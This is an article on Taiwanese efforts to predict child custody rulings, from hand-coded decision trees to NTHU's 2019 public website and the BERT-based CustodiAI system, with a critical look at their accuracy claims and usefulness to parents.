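# Predicting child custody judgments in Taiwan: the AI project of Daw-Wei Wang and Lin Yun-hsien

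## Child custody law in Taiwan and the first statistical studies of rulings

Daw-Wei Wang (王道維) is a physicist at National Tsing Hua University (NTHU) in Taiwan. Lin Yun-hsien (林昀嫺), who also publishes as Yun-Hsien Diana Lin, teaches law there. They led a team that used published court rulings to predict which parent would get custody of a child after a divorce. NTHU announced their first predictor, a public trial website, in September 2019 under the title *AI 能斷家務事？* ("Can AI settle family matters?"). Wang and three co-authors later published a second system, CustodiAI (Juan, Chen and colleagues, 2023).

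Custody means the legal right and duty to raise a minor child and make decisions on the child's behalf. In everyday speech, people in Taiwan call it 監護權, but lawyers prefer 親權 because the Civil Code also uses 監護 for guardianship. A court can give custody to one parent (sole custody) or both (joint custody).

### How a court decides

Under Article 1055 of Taiwan's Civil Code, divorcing parents can settle custody by agreement, and a court normally decides only if they fail to reach one. In *Factors Determining Child Custody in Taiwan after Patriarchy's Decline*, Shao, Leflar and Huang (2022) report that 98 per cent of arrangements were voluntary in 2020, with judges deciding custody for 1,307 of the 56,045 children whose custody came up that year.

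Until 1996 the law favoured fathers. Article 1055 gave custody to the father unless the parents agreed or the court decided otherwise, and Article 1089 let him decide when the parents disagreed about a child. In 1994 the Constitutional Court held Article 1089 unconstitutional because it violated the equality of the sexes. Two years later the legislature rewrote both articles, replacing the preference for the father with the "best interests of the child" and allowing joint custody for the first time. Shao and colleagues cite an estimate that fathers won 80 to 90 per cent of decided cases before the reform. In *Custody Decisions in Social and Cultural Contexts*, Hung-En Liu (2004) reported that mothers had won overwhelmingly since.

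Article 1055-1 sets out what the judge must examine to find the child's best interests. Besides social workers' reports and the circumstances as a whole, it lists:

- the child's age, sex and health, and the number of children;
- the child's wishes and the needs of the child's development;
- each parent's age, occupation, character, health, finances and way of life;
- each parent's willingness to protect and bring up the child, and attitude towards doing so;
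- the emotional ties between the child and the parents, and between the child and others in the household;
- whether one parent has obstructed the other's rights and duties towards the child;
- the traditions, culture and values of different ethnic groups.

The legislature added the last two items in December 2013. The list has no weights or order of priority, so a judge choosing between a wealthier father and a mother with more time for the child has wide discretion. Some legal scholars defend this discretion because children's situations differ too much for any single factor to settle the matter. Sieh-Chuen Huang, a law scholar at National Taiwan University, and Hsuan-Lei Shao, who works in East Asian studies at National Taiwan Normal University, described the problem it creates for parents in *What Factors Determine Child Custody in Taiwan?* (2018). They argued that each parent can always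 find some item on the list that favors them, and neither can tell whose chances are better. Their article became the starting point for prediction in this field.

According to Shao and colleagues, judges in practice decide custody in two steps. They first consider whether joint custody is workable, which they tend to doubt when a couple's dispute has reached court. If they decide it is not, they compare the parents and choose one.

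### Rulings as data

Taiwan is a convenient place to study such decisions statistically because its courts must publish their rulings unless another law provides otherwise (Court Organization Act, Article 83, as published by the Office of the President in 2018). The Judicial Yuan (2014), which administers the courts, stated that its online search system holds, in principle, all public rulings since 2000. The Judicial Yuan (2021) then opened a data platform where registered users can obtain rulings for free. The platform's technical specification of August 2025 allows them to download full texts by program between midnight and six in the morning, provided they delete any ruling that the courts later withdraw.

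This collection is weakest on family cases. Huang and Shao found 263 suitable rulings for 2012, but only 80 for 2013 and 105 for 2014. Judges told them that the real caseload had not changed. One judge attributed the drop to a letter that reached the courts from about the end of 2012, in which the High Court said that the system was treating family cases as non-public for the time being because they contain private details. Courts also seem to differ in what they upload. Of the 2012 rulings, 57 came from the Taichung court and three from the Taipei court. Statistics from this collection describe the published cases, which may differ from the unpublished ones.

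The texts also have limits as evidence since, as Liu noted, some judges write from model drafts, inserting the names and facts of the case and leaving the reasoning unchanged.

Liu had also made the first count, covering 70 rulings from 1998 to 2000. Judges mentioned the social worker's report in 46 per cent of them, the parents' occupation and finances in 39 per cent and the child's wishes in 32 per cent. But a factor that a judge mentions may not affect the decision. For example, Yen-Ni Cheng's 2015 master's thesis on 540 rulings found that many judges invoked the principle that young children belong with their mothers. Mothers got sole custody in 79.4 per cent of cases with a child under two, but also in 80.6 per cent of cases with a child aged 12 to 17. Cheng concluded that judges used the principle to justify a result that did not depend on it.

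### From hand-coded factors to a decision tree

Huang and Shao wanted to rank the factors. They began with 2,031 first-instance rulings from 2012 to 2014 and removed 1,454 in which one parent did not want custody or had not made their wishes clear, usually because they failed to appear. They then removed 37 rulings involving a foreign or mainland Chinese spouse, and any that had not given one parent sole custody. That left 448 rulings on 690 children. Two people with legal training read the rulings separately and coded 19 factors for each child. Apart from the child's age and sex, they coded each factor as 1 if it favoured the father, 2 if it favoured neither parent, and 3 if it favoured the mother. A third person helped settle disagreements.

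A decision tree is a flow chart that a program builds from such a table. The program tries every factor and picks the one that best separates the children who went to their mothers from those who went to their fathers. It splits the children on that factor, repeats the search inside each group, and stops when no remaining factor makes a significant difference. Huang and Shao built their tree on 483 of the children and set aside 207 to test it.

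Mothers had received custody of 80 per cent of the 483 children used to build the decision tree. The tree first split the cases by primary caregiver. Where the judge found that this was the father, he got custody in 83 per cent of cases, but only in a third if parent-child interaction favoured the mother. In all other cases, the mother got custody 93 per cent of the time. The tree then split this second group by the child's wishes. Children who preferred their father went to him in 83 per cent of cases, and the rest went to their mothers in 97 per cent. The tree used no other factors, including the parents' finances and the child's age and sex. It correctly predicted the outcome for 95.2 per cent of the 207 test children.

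The pattern also held for later rulings. Ching-Wen Chiang (姜晴文), a student of Huang and Shao, built a slightly adjusted decision tree from rulings of 2009 to 2016, applied it to those of 2017 and predicted about 97 per cent of them correctly. But Chiang's sample covered custody cases generally, including those in which only one parent asks for the child, which are easy to predict.

It is harder to tell from the decision tree whether judges favour mothers. Shao and colleagues, who extended the work to 1,126 children and the years up to 2017, thought that judges largely did not. Fathers who were primary caregivers got sole custody in 85 per cent of cases, so mothers seemed to win because they had usually been the caregivers. But Huang and Shao had also found that when neither parent had an advantage in caregiving, custody still went mostly to the mother. The coders also relied on the judge's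 finding of who the caregiver was, so the tree would not reveal a bias in that finding.

Huang and Shao (2019), in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Analytics*, then quantified the ranking by applying gradient boosting to the same 690 children. This method builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Each factor is weighted by how much it improves the predictions. The primary caregiver had a weight of 0.356, the child's wishes 0.267 and parent-child interaction 0.152, leaving less than a quarter of the total for the other 16 factors. These weights measure how useful each factor is for prediction in this sample, and a judge could not properly apply them as law. The model had an accuracy of 95.7 per cent and an F1-score of 0.927. The article also used charts to break down individual predictions, so that a lawyer could see which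 factors had pushed a given case towards one parent.

### What accuracy and F1-score measure

Accuracy is the share of cases for which a model predicts the right outcome. It makes a model look better than it is when one outcome dominates. If 80 of 100 children went to their mothers, a useless program that always answers "mother" would have an accuracy of 80 per cent.

The F1-score covers one outcome at a time. For fathers, it combines precision (the share of the program's "father" answers that are right) with recall (the share of the real father cases that the program finds):

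F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The program that always answers "mother" finds none of the 20 father cases, so its F1-score for fathers is 0, although its F1-score for mothers is 0.89. If a second program answers "father" 20 times and is right 15 times, its accuracy is 90 per cent. Its precision and recall for fathers are both 15 out of 20, so its F1-score for fathers is 0.75.

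The same gap appears in real results, but it is smaller. In a test on 226 children, the tree of Shao and colleagues had an F1-score of 0.978 for mothers. The counts from that test give about 0.90 for fathers, because 7 of the 44 "father" predictions were wrong.

### Working from the text alone

All these models depend on people who first read the rulings and record by hand whom the judge preferred on each point. This coding is slow, and it is the hardest part of the work. Shao and colleagues acknowledged a related limit. Their factors are the facts as the judge found them, so parents who still dispute those facts cannot be sure what to enter.

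Huang and Shao (2020), in *Applying Natural Language Processing and Text Mining to Classifying Child Custody Cases*, left out the coding. They again used 448 sole-custody rulings from 2012 to 2014, but only some of the paragraphs in each. A program split the Chinese text into words and counted how often each one occurred in each ruling. A neural network, a model that adjusts a large set of numerical weights until its outputs fit the training examples, then sorted the rulings by whether custody went to the mother or the father. Accuracy fell to 77.25 per cent, with an average F1-score of 0.867.

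That is a poor result. If the test rulings resembled the 690 children, a program that always answered "mother" would have done slightly better on both measures. The F1-score is so far above the accuracy that it must be the score for mothers, the more common outcome. The two figures imply that the network correctly recognised only about 3 fathers' cases in every 100 test rulings, although perhaps 20 had gone to fathers. Huang and Shao took the experiment as confirmation that a machine can "read" legal texts to some extent, though on these figures the extent was small.

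A table of word counts ignores word order, so "The mother cared for the child better than the father" and the same sentence with the parents reversed produce identical rows. Judges also often call the parents "plaintiff" and "defendant", and the published rulings often leave out their names. Shao and colleagues mention a 2013 Taipei case in which a reader can tell that the plaintiff is the mother only from a report that the plaintiff is breastfeeding. A system that starts from the text of a ruling has to work out which parent a passage is about and whether it counts for or against that parent.

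### Lin and Wang's own count

In *Judicial Decisions on Post-divorce Child Custody*, a paper for a conference in Copenhagen in July 2019, Lin and Wang (2019) used newer rulings to ask which factors take priority, whether judges generally favour the father or the mother after considering them, and whether an algorithm can predict the decision once someone has gathered the facts properly. They described a four-year, government-funded project that was still in progress and had more than two thousand labelled rulings.

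Some early findings appear on an undated NTHU poster, Lin and Wang's *Empirical Studies on Judicial Decisions of Child Custody According to Civil Code*. It covers rulings from 2015 to 2017 in which both parents wanted custody, which made up 41 per cent of all post-divorce custody cases. Unlike Huang and Shao, Lin and Wang included joint custody cases.

| Outcome | Father filed the case (224) | Mother filed the case (305) |
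|---|---|---|
| Sole custody to the mother | 136 (60.7%) | 208 (68.2%) |
| Sole custody to the father | 44 (19.6%) | 48 (15.7%) |
| Joint custody | 44 (19.6%) | 49 (16.1%) |

The poster's running text gives somewhat lower figures for mothers, 63 per cent overall and 55 per cent where the father filed. In both sets of figures, mothers did far better than fathers, and filing first made only a modest difference. These results do not show whether the courts favoured mothers, because the table does not separate parents who had been the main carers from those who had not.

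Lin and Wang also counted how often judges cited each of 13 factors for or against a parent. When fathers won, the factors judges cited most often in their favour were their relationship with the child, their intentions and abilities as parents, and their support system. The list for winning mothers was similar. When mothers won, the factor cited most often against the father was his relationship with the child. Like Huang and Shao, Lin and Wang found no support for the common belief that the better-off parent usually gets the child. A factor that judges cite equally often for winning mothers and winning fathers cannot by itself indicate who will win. Predicting a ruling requires knowing whether each factor counts for or against each parent in the individual case. In September 2019, the team asked visitors to its website to supply this information.

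## The 2019 website, its purpose and its reception

The team presented its website on 20 September 2019, the day it went online, at a workshop on artificial intelligence and society organised by Lin's department, the Institute of Law for Science and Technology. According to NTHU's Chinese announcement, the public could try the site for a week, and the team would use their comments to improve it. In *Predicting Judicial Decisions on Post-divorce Child Custody by Machine Learning with NLP*, the abstract of a talk given the following May, Wang (2020) still invited people to test the site, so it had either stayed up longer or come back.

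### Entering a case

Visitors entered points for and against each parent, either by ticking conditions on a list or by writing ordinary sentences. Within seconds, the site returned the probabilities of sole custody to the mother, sole custody to the father, and joint custody. Visitors could also test whether the program classified a sentence as favourable or unfavourable, and look up earlier cases. Wang compared the technology to Apple's Siri because users did not need to know the law well or fill in a complicated form.

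NTHU illustrated this with a couple called Chun-chiao (春嬌) and Chih-ming (志明), stock names in Taiwan. Chih-ming has had an affair, and Chun-chiao fears losing the child if the divorce goes to court. She enters that she is the child's main carer, can offer a stable life and gets on well with the child. She enters that Chih-ming has a proper job and earns enough to support her and the child. She does not mention the affair. The site gives her a 72 per cent chance of sole custody and him 13 per cent, with 15 per cent for joint custody.

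These figures are easier to judge beside the contested cases on Lin and Wang's poster:

| Outcome | Forecast for Chun-chiao | All 529 disputes | The 305 that mothers filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole custody to the mother | 72% | 65.0% | 68.2% |
| Sole custody to the father | 13% | 17.4% | 15.7% |
| Joint custody | 15% | 17.6% | 16.1% |

Someone who knew only that both parents wanted the child could have given Chun-chiao a 65 per cent chance. Her entries added 7 points, or about 4 if she was the one who filed, which is a modest gain for a mother who is the main carer. If joint custody is excluded, her forecast becomes 85 per cent. In Huang and Shao's decision tree, mothers won 93 per cent of the sole-custody cases in which the judge had not found the father to be the primary caregiver. Her figure may be lower because of Chih-ming's income, or because the NTHU model gave caregiving less weight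 than the tree did, but one example is not enough to tell.

The announcement adds that Chun-chiao could improve her chances by entering another point in her favour, such as that her own mother lives nearby and can help look after the child, but it gives no new figure. An improvement is plausible, since a parent's support system was among the factors that judges cited most often in favour of winning parents. But the site could not check whether the grandmother was able or willing to help. In court, a social worker may look into such a statement and the other parent can dispute it. The model learned from sentences that judges wrote after hearing the evidence, while Chun-chiao was giving her own account.

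A forecast of 72 per cent also needs to be well calibrated, meaning that about 72 of every 100 mothers who receive it should win sole custody. A model can predict most winners correctly and still be poorly calibrated. NTHU published no calibration results and gave no margin of error in its announcements. The 2023 system, CustodiAI, did include an error estimate with its forecasts.

### The claims about accuracy

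National Tsing Hua University put the system's accuracy at 90 per cent in the English version of its announcement, *An AI System to Predict the Outcome of Child Custody Cases* (2019), and said in the Chinese version that it could exceed 90 per cent. The model was trained on more than 2,000 rulings from 2015 to 2017, according to both versions. Neither version reported the number of test cases, the accuracy for each outcome, or whether the test included joint custody.

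Wang's 2020 abstract reports an accuracy of up to 93.23 per cent when the model chose only between father and mother, and 81.53 per cent when joint custody was a third option. It attributes the drop to "interference" between cases in which the mother got custody and cases in which both parents did. The figure announced in 2019 therefore probably describes the choice between father and mother, although the site's forecasts covered all three outcomes.

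The model was still much more accurate than guessing. If the test cases had the same mix of outcomes as the 529 disputes on the poster, a program that always answered "mother" would have scored 79 per cent with two possible outcomes and 65 per cent with three. On that assumption, Wang's model avoided about two-thirds of that program's errors with two outcomes and just under half with three.

Some of the 2,000 rulings may have been easy to predict, since in most post-divorce cases the parents did not both want custody. The announcements do not make clear whether the team also tested its model on cases where only one parent wanted custody. If it did, those cases would have raised the accuracy without making the model more useful to parents in a real dispute.

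They also give few details of the method. Li Yalun (李亞倫), the team's chief data scientist, mentioned a neural network, a special way of labelling the rulings, and data augmentation (making extra training examples from existing ones). The team was seeking a patent on its techniques. In the 2022 essay *腦、科技與法律*, NTHU student 陳濬萱 summarised the project's web page, which gave a much larger total of 26,209 rulings from courts at all levels. The researchers split the Chinese text into words with the help of a legal dictionary, then used one program to find groups of words that tend to occur together and another to compress each text into a short numerical code. A neural network made the prediction from the result. It is unclear from the essay whether the public website worked this way.

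NTHU called the site the first in Taiwan to predict family rulings with natural language processing, the use of computers to analyse human language. But Huang and Shao had already submitted their experiment on the text of custody rulings to a law journal in November 2018, and the journal accepted it in June 2019, three months before the site launched. Their model sorted finished rulings, however, and was much less accurate. NTHU has a better claim to the first such predictor that parents could try themselves.

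### Would a forecast help parents settle?

Lin presented the site as a way to keep families out of court. Lin argued that a lawsuit is not necessarily the best way to resolve grievances that have built up in a family over years, and that parents might be more willing to agree if both could see the likely result beforehand. The English announcement added that this would reduce the courts' backlog of custody cases. Huang and Shao had similarly suggested in 2019 that their own model could encourage parents to mediate or settle by giving them better information about the likely ruling.

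The classic account of such negotiations is *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (1979), a study of divorce by the American law scholars Robert Mnookin and Lewis Kornhauser. They argued that parents negotiate based on what they expect a court to order if the talks fail, so the parent whom the court would probably favour can demand more. Costs, attitudes to risk and the parents' own wishes also affect the outcome.

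A simple model from the economics of litigation shows how a forecast might help. Suppose that each parent values sole custody at V, expressed in money, and that a trial would cost each of them c. The mother believes that she would win with probability m, and the father believes that he would win with probability f. She then expects mV − c from a trial, and he expects fV − c. They can find a settlement that both prefer to a trial only if these two amounts add up to less than V, which means that:

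m + f − 1 < 2c ÷ V

If the mother puts her chances at 90 per cent and the father puts his at 50, the left side is 0.4. If a trial would cost each of them a tenth of V, the right side is 0.2, and they go to court. If both accept a forecast of 80 per cent for her and 20 for him, the left side falls to zero and they have a reason to settle.

This supports Lin's argument, but only if the parents fail to settle because they are too optimistic about winning. Most parents would value custody far more than their legal costs. The right side is then close to zero, and even a slight disagreement about the odds is enough to cause a trial. The model also assumes that parents can trade time with the child, or money, until both are satisfied. Parents who go to court out of anger, or because they fear for the child's safety, may do so whatever the odds. Lin's description of family disputes suggests that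 many parents are in this position.

The two parents would also have to accept the same forecast. The website relied on what one visitor entered, so if Chih-ming had described the marriage, he would probably have entered different facts and received a different figure. Both parents could then have become more confident. Lawyers now see something similar with general AI tools. Stashenko (2026), in *AI is reshaping family law practice, but attorneys worry about DIY research*, reports that the American lawyer Bettina Hindin warned about clients with unrealistic expectations of their cases. A mediator could avoid this problem by entering agreed facts with both parents present, although parents who can agree on the facts have already settled part of their dispute.

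Even a forecast that both parents accept would change their bargaining positions. Mnookin and Kornhauser pointed out that uncertainty hurts the parent who is less willing to gamble. A mother who cannot bear even a small risk of losing her child may give up maintenance to avoid a trial that she would probably win. A reliable forecast would protect her. But a father who sees 13 per cent beside his name might give up custody, or accept less time with the child, even if the model had underestimated his chances. Nobody would then find out that the forecast was wrong, because there would be no ruling to compare it with.

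This risk is greater for parents who cannot afford a lawyer, because a parent with a lawyer can ask why a forecast might not fit the case. According to the Legal Futures article *"No vision" on use of AI by family justice system*, the British researcher Aliya Saied-Tessier warned that people who cannot pay for good advice may turn to lower-quality software, and that nobody knows how well these tools work. The warning appeared in a briefing for the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory, which studies the family courts.

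Judges also scrutinize settlements less than rulings. Taiwanese courts can change an agreement that harms the child, on application or on their own initiative, as 陳又溥 (2022) explains in *什麼是未成年子女親權的「酌定」與「改定」？*, a guide for the public. But most requests to change custody concern a parent who has neglected or harmed the child since getting custody, rather than the original agreement. A settlement that follows a poor forecast could stand for years without a judge examining it. If the courts of 2015 to 2017 undervalued some kinds of parent, private agreements based on the forecast would repeat that pattern.

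Parents in Taiwan already settle nearly all custody questions themselves. The few cases left to judges may take up much of the courts' time, so preventing some of them would still help reduce the backlog. But a free public website would also reach many couples who were never going to court, and they might now bargain over the percentage it gives them.

### Learning from the couples who did not settle

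The website was meant for parents who might still reach an agreement, but its model was trained on rulings in cases where parents had failed to agree. Statisticians call this a selection problem, because the cases in the data differ systematically from those to which people apply the results. The difference is large here. Judges decide custody for about 2 per cent of the children whose custody must be settled, and both parents want custody in about 41 per cent of those cases, so such disputes involve roughly one child in a hundred. This estimate is crude, because it combines different years and counts cases in one step and children in the other. The training data also leave out unpublished family rulings.

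This could skew a forecast in either direction. When one parent is clearly better placed, the other has little reason to fight, so the cases that reach a ruling may be unusually close. A model trained on them would then understate the stronger parent's chances in an ordinary case. But some parents go to court because of violence or a complete breakdown in communication, and their cases may be one-sided.

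The problem is clearest with joint custody, because judges are reluctant to order it for couples whose dispute has reached court. A couple who still cooperate well might see a prediction of 15 per cent for joint custody and conclude that it is a poor choice for them. But the figure estimates how often judges impose joint custody on couples in conflict, and is very weak evidence of how well it would suit parents who chose it.

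Amica, an Australian online platform, shows one way to reduce the problem. It uses AI to help separating couples divide their property and make parenting arrangements, as Sourdin and Li (2022) describe in *Using artificial intelligence to help sort out divorce*. The government built it for couples on fairly good terms whose affairs are not complicated. Its property suggestions take account of what similar couples commonly agree as well as how courts usually decide, according to Legal Futures' *Australia uses AI to help separating couples split assets*. A custody predictor could do the same only if its developers had a large collection of private custody agreements, but the Taiwanese team had built its model on court rulings.

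### Reception

There is little evidence of how the public received the site. The two university announcements quote only team members and appeared too early to include results from the trial week. Wang's May 2020 abstract gives no visitor numbers and mentions no visitor comments. Reactions from judges, practising lawyers, social workers or parents in 2019 are hard to find, as are replies from the team.

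The public trial began before the team had settled how people should use the system and what safeguards it needed. Lin said at the launch that the team would consult more legal scholars, lawyers, court staff and social workers on both questions.

In the 2022 essay, 陳濬萱, writing from within the university, welcomed the project and hoped that widespread prediction would teach ordinary people which circumstances lead to which rulings, so that they could keep a check on the courts. Lin's purpose was different: to help parents negotiate at home. They need a model that is reliable for their own family, while keeping a check on the courts would require one that people can use to compare judges' decisions. The team kept to the original aim, and when Juan and colleagues published CustodiAI in 2023, they again proposed it for settling disputes out of court.

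## CustodiAI in 2023: how it works and how well it predicts

Wang's co-authors on CustodiAI were Yining Juan and Hsin-Hsi Chen, computer scientists at National Taiwan University, and Chung-Chi Chen of the Japanese research institute AIST. Juan and colleagues presented the system, with an online demonstration, at a computational linguistics conference in November 2023. Lin was not an author, but they thanked Lin and three others at NTHU for annotating the rulings. Like the 2019 site, CustodiAI predicts sole custody for the mother, sole custody for the father, or joint custody. It was mainly meant to improve predictions of joint custody, the outcome earlier models had most trouble predicting.

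### The rulings and their labels

The team took 2015–2017 rulings from the Judicial Yuan's open data and filtered them with the keywords "divorce", "discretion" and "the best interests of the child". This gave 1,343 rulings on custody after divorce. Experts read them and picked out the 529 in which both parents sought custody. Judges gave sole custody to the plaintiff in 252 of these, sole custody to the defendant in 184, and joint custody in 93. Regrouping the cases in Lin and Wang's poster by who filed gives the same totals, so the poster and CustodiAI almost certainly use the same data.

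Cases in which only one parent wanted the child may have inflated the 2019 figures, but they cannot have inflated CustodiAI's accuracy, because the other 814 rulings were left out.

The experts marked every passage of 20 to 200 Chinese characters in which the judge gave a reason for or against a parent. They found 4,153 of these rationale paragraphs, about eight per ruling. Of these, 1,637 favoured the plaintiff and 423 went against them, while 1,475 favoured the defendant and 618 went against them. Judges thus gave about three favourable reasons for every unfavourable one. In one unfavourable paragraph, the judge took a plaintiff's imprisonment on drug charges during pregnancy as a sign of an improper attitude to parenthood. In another, the judge considered the child's bond weaker with the defendant, who lectured at a university and also taught baking.

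The experts also labelled each paragraph with one or more of 13 custody factors:

- the child's age, wishes and development;
- the parent's occupation, finances, health, character and living conditions;
- who has been the primary caregiver;
- the parent's willingness and ability to bring up the child;
- the parent's friendliness towards the other parent;
- the affection between parent and child;
- the parent's support system, such as relatives who can help.

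Juan and colleagues drew the factors from Article 1055-1 and earlier research, and report that these factors cover almost everything judges mentioned. The list has separate entries for caregiving and the support system, which the article does not name, but none for the child's sex or the traditions of ethnic groups, which are in the article.

### Training in two stages

CustodiAI is built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Google trained BERT to predict hidden words in a large body of general text, and the model turns any passage into a list of 768 numbers that reflects its content. Developers usually adapt BERT to a task by fine-tuning it, or training it further on examples of that task. But 529 rulings are a small set for fine-tuning, and general text contains little about how judges compare parents. Juan and colleagues therefore added a training stage between the general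 training and fine-tuning, and called the method Intermediate Self-Supervised Training (ISST).

In the first stage, BERT learns to classify single rationale paragraphs as favourable or unfavourable. The team balanced the two kinds, because a model trained mostly on favourable paragraphs could carry that bias into the next stage. This stage gives BERT thousands of short training examples before it processes whole cases.

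In the second stage, the model learns to predict custody. The program sorts the paragraphs of a ruling into four groups: for the plaintiff, against the plaintiff, for the defendant and against the defendant. Before the text of each group, it adds a short sentence naming the party's favourable or unfavourable factors. BERT processes the groups one at a time and produces 768 numbers for each. The program joins these in a fixed order into a list of 3,072 numbers, which a small neural network uses to choose one of the three outcomes. Training adjusts both the network and BERT to reduce errors in this choice. The team also trained the model on examples with only the factors or only the text, so that users could enter either or both.

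BERT reads the groups separately because it accepts at most 512 tokens at a time. A token is a unit of text, usually one character in Chinese. Juan and colleagues put the average length of the four groups together at 2,549 tokens, so reading them all at once would lose most of the material. But a quarter of 2,549 is 637, still over the limit, and the favourable groups must be longer than that. Juan and colleagues do not explain what happens to the excess. The 2,549 figure is also hard to reconcile with the length of the paragraphs, since eight paragraphs of at most 200 characters total no more than 1,600. If the true average is closer to 1,600, most groups would fit.

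Juan and colleagues use the term "self-supervised" in an unusual way. It normally describes training in which the answers come from the data itself, as when a model predicts a hidden word. They use it because the first stage trains the model to predict the favourable and unfavourable labels, which are part of its input later. But legal experts wrote those labels by hand, so most researchers would call the first stage supervised. Anyone who wants to copy the method would first need someone to read and label the rulings.

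CustodiAI also avoids the problem that made Huang and Shao's word counts fail, because experts have already labeled which parent each passage helps or harms.

### How accurate it was

The team tested ISST by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the rulings into five groups, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every group. They compared it with three alternatives. The first was BERT without the intermediate stage. The second was Lawformer, a model for long Chinese legal documents that had been trained to predict hidden words in legal text. The third was Cluster, which had first been trained to identify which group a text belonged to, after a program had grouped similar texts without human labels.

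| Method | Accuracy, sole custody only | Accuracy, all three outcomes | F1, plaintiff | F1, defendant | F1, joint custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 95.91 ± 1.54 | 83.77 ± 4.48 | 92.73 | 85.24 | 53.12 ± 10.55 |
| Lawformer | 94.55 ± 0.85 | 85.38 ± 4.36 | 92.06 | 89.25 | 51.94 ± 10.64 |
| Cluster | 97.73 ± 1.44 | 85.85 ± 3.30 | 95.74 | 84.62 | 65.00 ± 3.77 |
| ISST | 98.85 ± 2.43 | 90.57 ± 3.07 | 95.83 | 89.74 | 78.95 ± 7.70 |

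A program that always answered "plaintiff" would be right in 47.6 per cent of the 529 cases, and one that always chose the mother would be right in 65 per cent. ISST is far more accurate than both. With three outcomes, its error rate was also about half that of the model in Wang's 2020 abstract, which had an accuracy of 81.53 per cent, though the two may not have been tested on the same cases.

When joint custody is left out, all four methods do very well, with little difference between them. The gain from ISST is in joint custody, but the evidence for it is limited. Each test group contained only 18 or 19 joint custody cases, so a few rulings could move the F1-score by several points. The ± values, which measure how much the results varied between groups, are also large for joint custody.

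The 90.57 per cent may also come from a single test group. A fifth of the rulings is about 106, and 96 right answers out of 106 make 90.57 per cent. The three F1-scores fit the same group if it had the usual mix of outcomes:

| Outcome | Rulings in the group | Predicted by ISST | Predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole custody to the plaintiff | 50 | 46 | 46 |
| Sole custody to the defendant | 37 | 41 | 35 |
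| Joint custody | 19 | 19 | 15 |

These counts reproduce all four published percentages to two decimal places, which would be unlikely if the percentages were averages over five groups. Juan and colleagues' abstract also reports accuracy of "up to" 90.57 per cent, which suggests that this was the best group. The average would then be lower, probably by a few points. Cluster's three-outcome figures also fit a single group, with 91 right answers, but those for plain BERT and Lawformer do not. The comparison may therefore be between some models' best results and other models' averages. On these counts, ISST got five more rulings right than Cluster, and its total included 15 correct joint custody cases, compared with 13 for Cluster.

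Juan and colleagues also tried training BERT in the first stage to identify which custody factor a paragraph was about, instead of whether the paragraph was favourable. Accuracy with three outcomes fell to 83.46 per cent, about the same as for plain BERT. They concluded that an intermediate task helps only if it is closely related to the final one, and that judges attend more to whether the circumstances favour a parent than to which factors those circumstances fall under. This agrees with Lin and Wang's earlier count, in which judges cited much the same factors for winning mothers and winning fathers.

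A simpler explanation is that BERT may have learned the factor task badly. Choosing between 13 factors is harder than choosing between two labels, each factor has fewer examples, and some paragraphs belong to several factors at once. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, and Juan and colleagues do not report how well the model did in its first stage.

### Recognising an outcome and forecasting one

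Even an average of 90 per cent would not mean that CustodiAI could correctly forecast a judge's decision for nine in ten parents. Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols divided research on "prediction" into three tasks in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2022). Outcome identification means finding the decision in the text of a ruling. Outcome-based categorisation means sorting finished rulings by their result, using other parts of the text. Only outcome forecasting concerns decisions that a court has yet to make, and it requires material that existed before the decision.

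Researchers call all three "prediction". For example, *Advanced neural network-based model for predicting court decisions on child custody* (2024) describes a system that was trained on 3,000 annotated rulings and picks out the plaintiff's request, the court's decision and the main arguments. This is identification, which is useful for searching an archive but would not help a parent who is still waiting for a ruling.

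CustodiAI's test is an easy categorisation task because the model receives the judge's own reasons, already sorted by experts according to which parent they favour. A judge who has decided for the mother will usually explain what favours her and what counts against the father, and may leave out points that did not matter. A simple program could probably get many cases right by counting the paragraphs on each side. Juan and colleagues did not test such a program, so their results do not show how much of the accuracy comes from BERT's processing of the text and how much from the experts' sorting.

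The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the European Court of Human Rights. The court publishes summaries of some complaints, based on the applicant's account, often years before it rules. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021) trained the same kinds of model on the same cases twice, once with these early summaries and once with the facts as stated in the final judgments. For judgments of 2019, the best model had an average F1-score of 0.92 with the facts from the judgments and 0.64 with the early summaries. Its scores for 2016, 2017 and 2018 were also lower with the early summaries, but only by 0.16 to 0.18. For 2020, the gap disappeared because the scores with the facts from the judgments dropped sharply, and Medvedeva and colleagues could not explain the drop.

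The drop has two possible causes. The final judgment may describe the facts in a way that suits the result, and it also contains the government's side of the story, which the early summary lacks. Medvedeva and colleagues ruled out a third cause, the greater length of the judgments, because trimming them did not consistently lower the scores. The first two causes would both apply to parents in a custody dispute, because neither parent has the judge's account and each knows only part of what the other will tell the court.

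Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, found the same weakness across the field. Of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions, only 12 used data suitable for forecasting, and those 12 reported scores between 56 and 79 per cent. They also criticised a system that asks users questions only a judge can settle with authority, because the user then has to supply part of the decision. CustodiAI has this problem too, and Shao and colleagues had already acknowledged it in their own model.

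A newer experiment is more encouraging for models trained on finished rulings. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied 33,158 claims before the UK Employment Tribunal. Among the 5,000 three-word phrases that their model used, they identified 200 that give away the result, such as "claimant failed to". A model that saw only those 200 phrases had an average F1-score of 56.07, against 62.27 for the full model. When they removed the phrases and retrained the model, it still scored 61.62, so although the full model had used the phrases, it could do nearly as well without them.

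That result does not easily apply to CustodiAI. Watson and colleagues used short summaries of the facts, which a language model wrote under instructions to leave out the outcome. Even so, two legal reviewers agreed on only 73 per cent of a sample of phrases when asked which ones revealed the outcome. The judge's evaluation appears throughout CustodiAI's input and is explicit in the labels, so removing it would leave little of the method.

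Juan and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty, warning that predictions may be less accurate for lay users because they may not be able to write as judges do. To help, the demonstration site offers sample sentences based on real rulings, which users can select and adapt. These make the style of the input more like the training data, but a parent can select a judge's phrase such as "stable parenting capacities" without a judge having found it to be true. Parents are also likely to give many reasons in their own favour and against the other parent, whereas judges mostly wrote favourable paragraphs about both.

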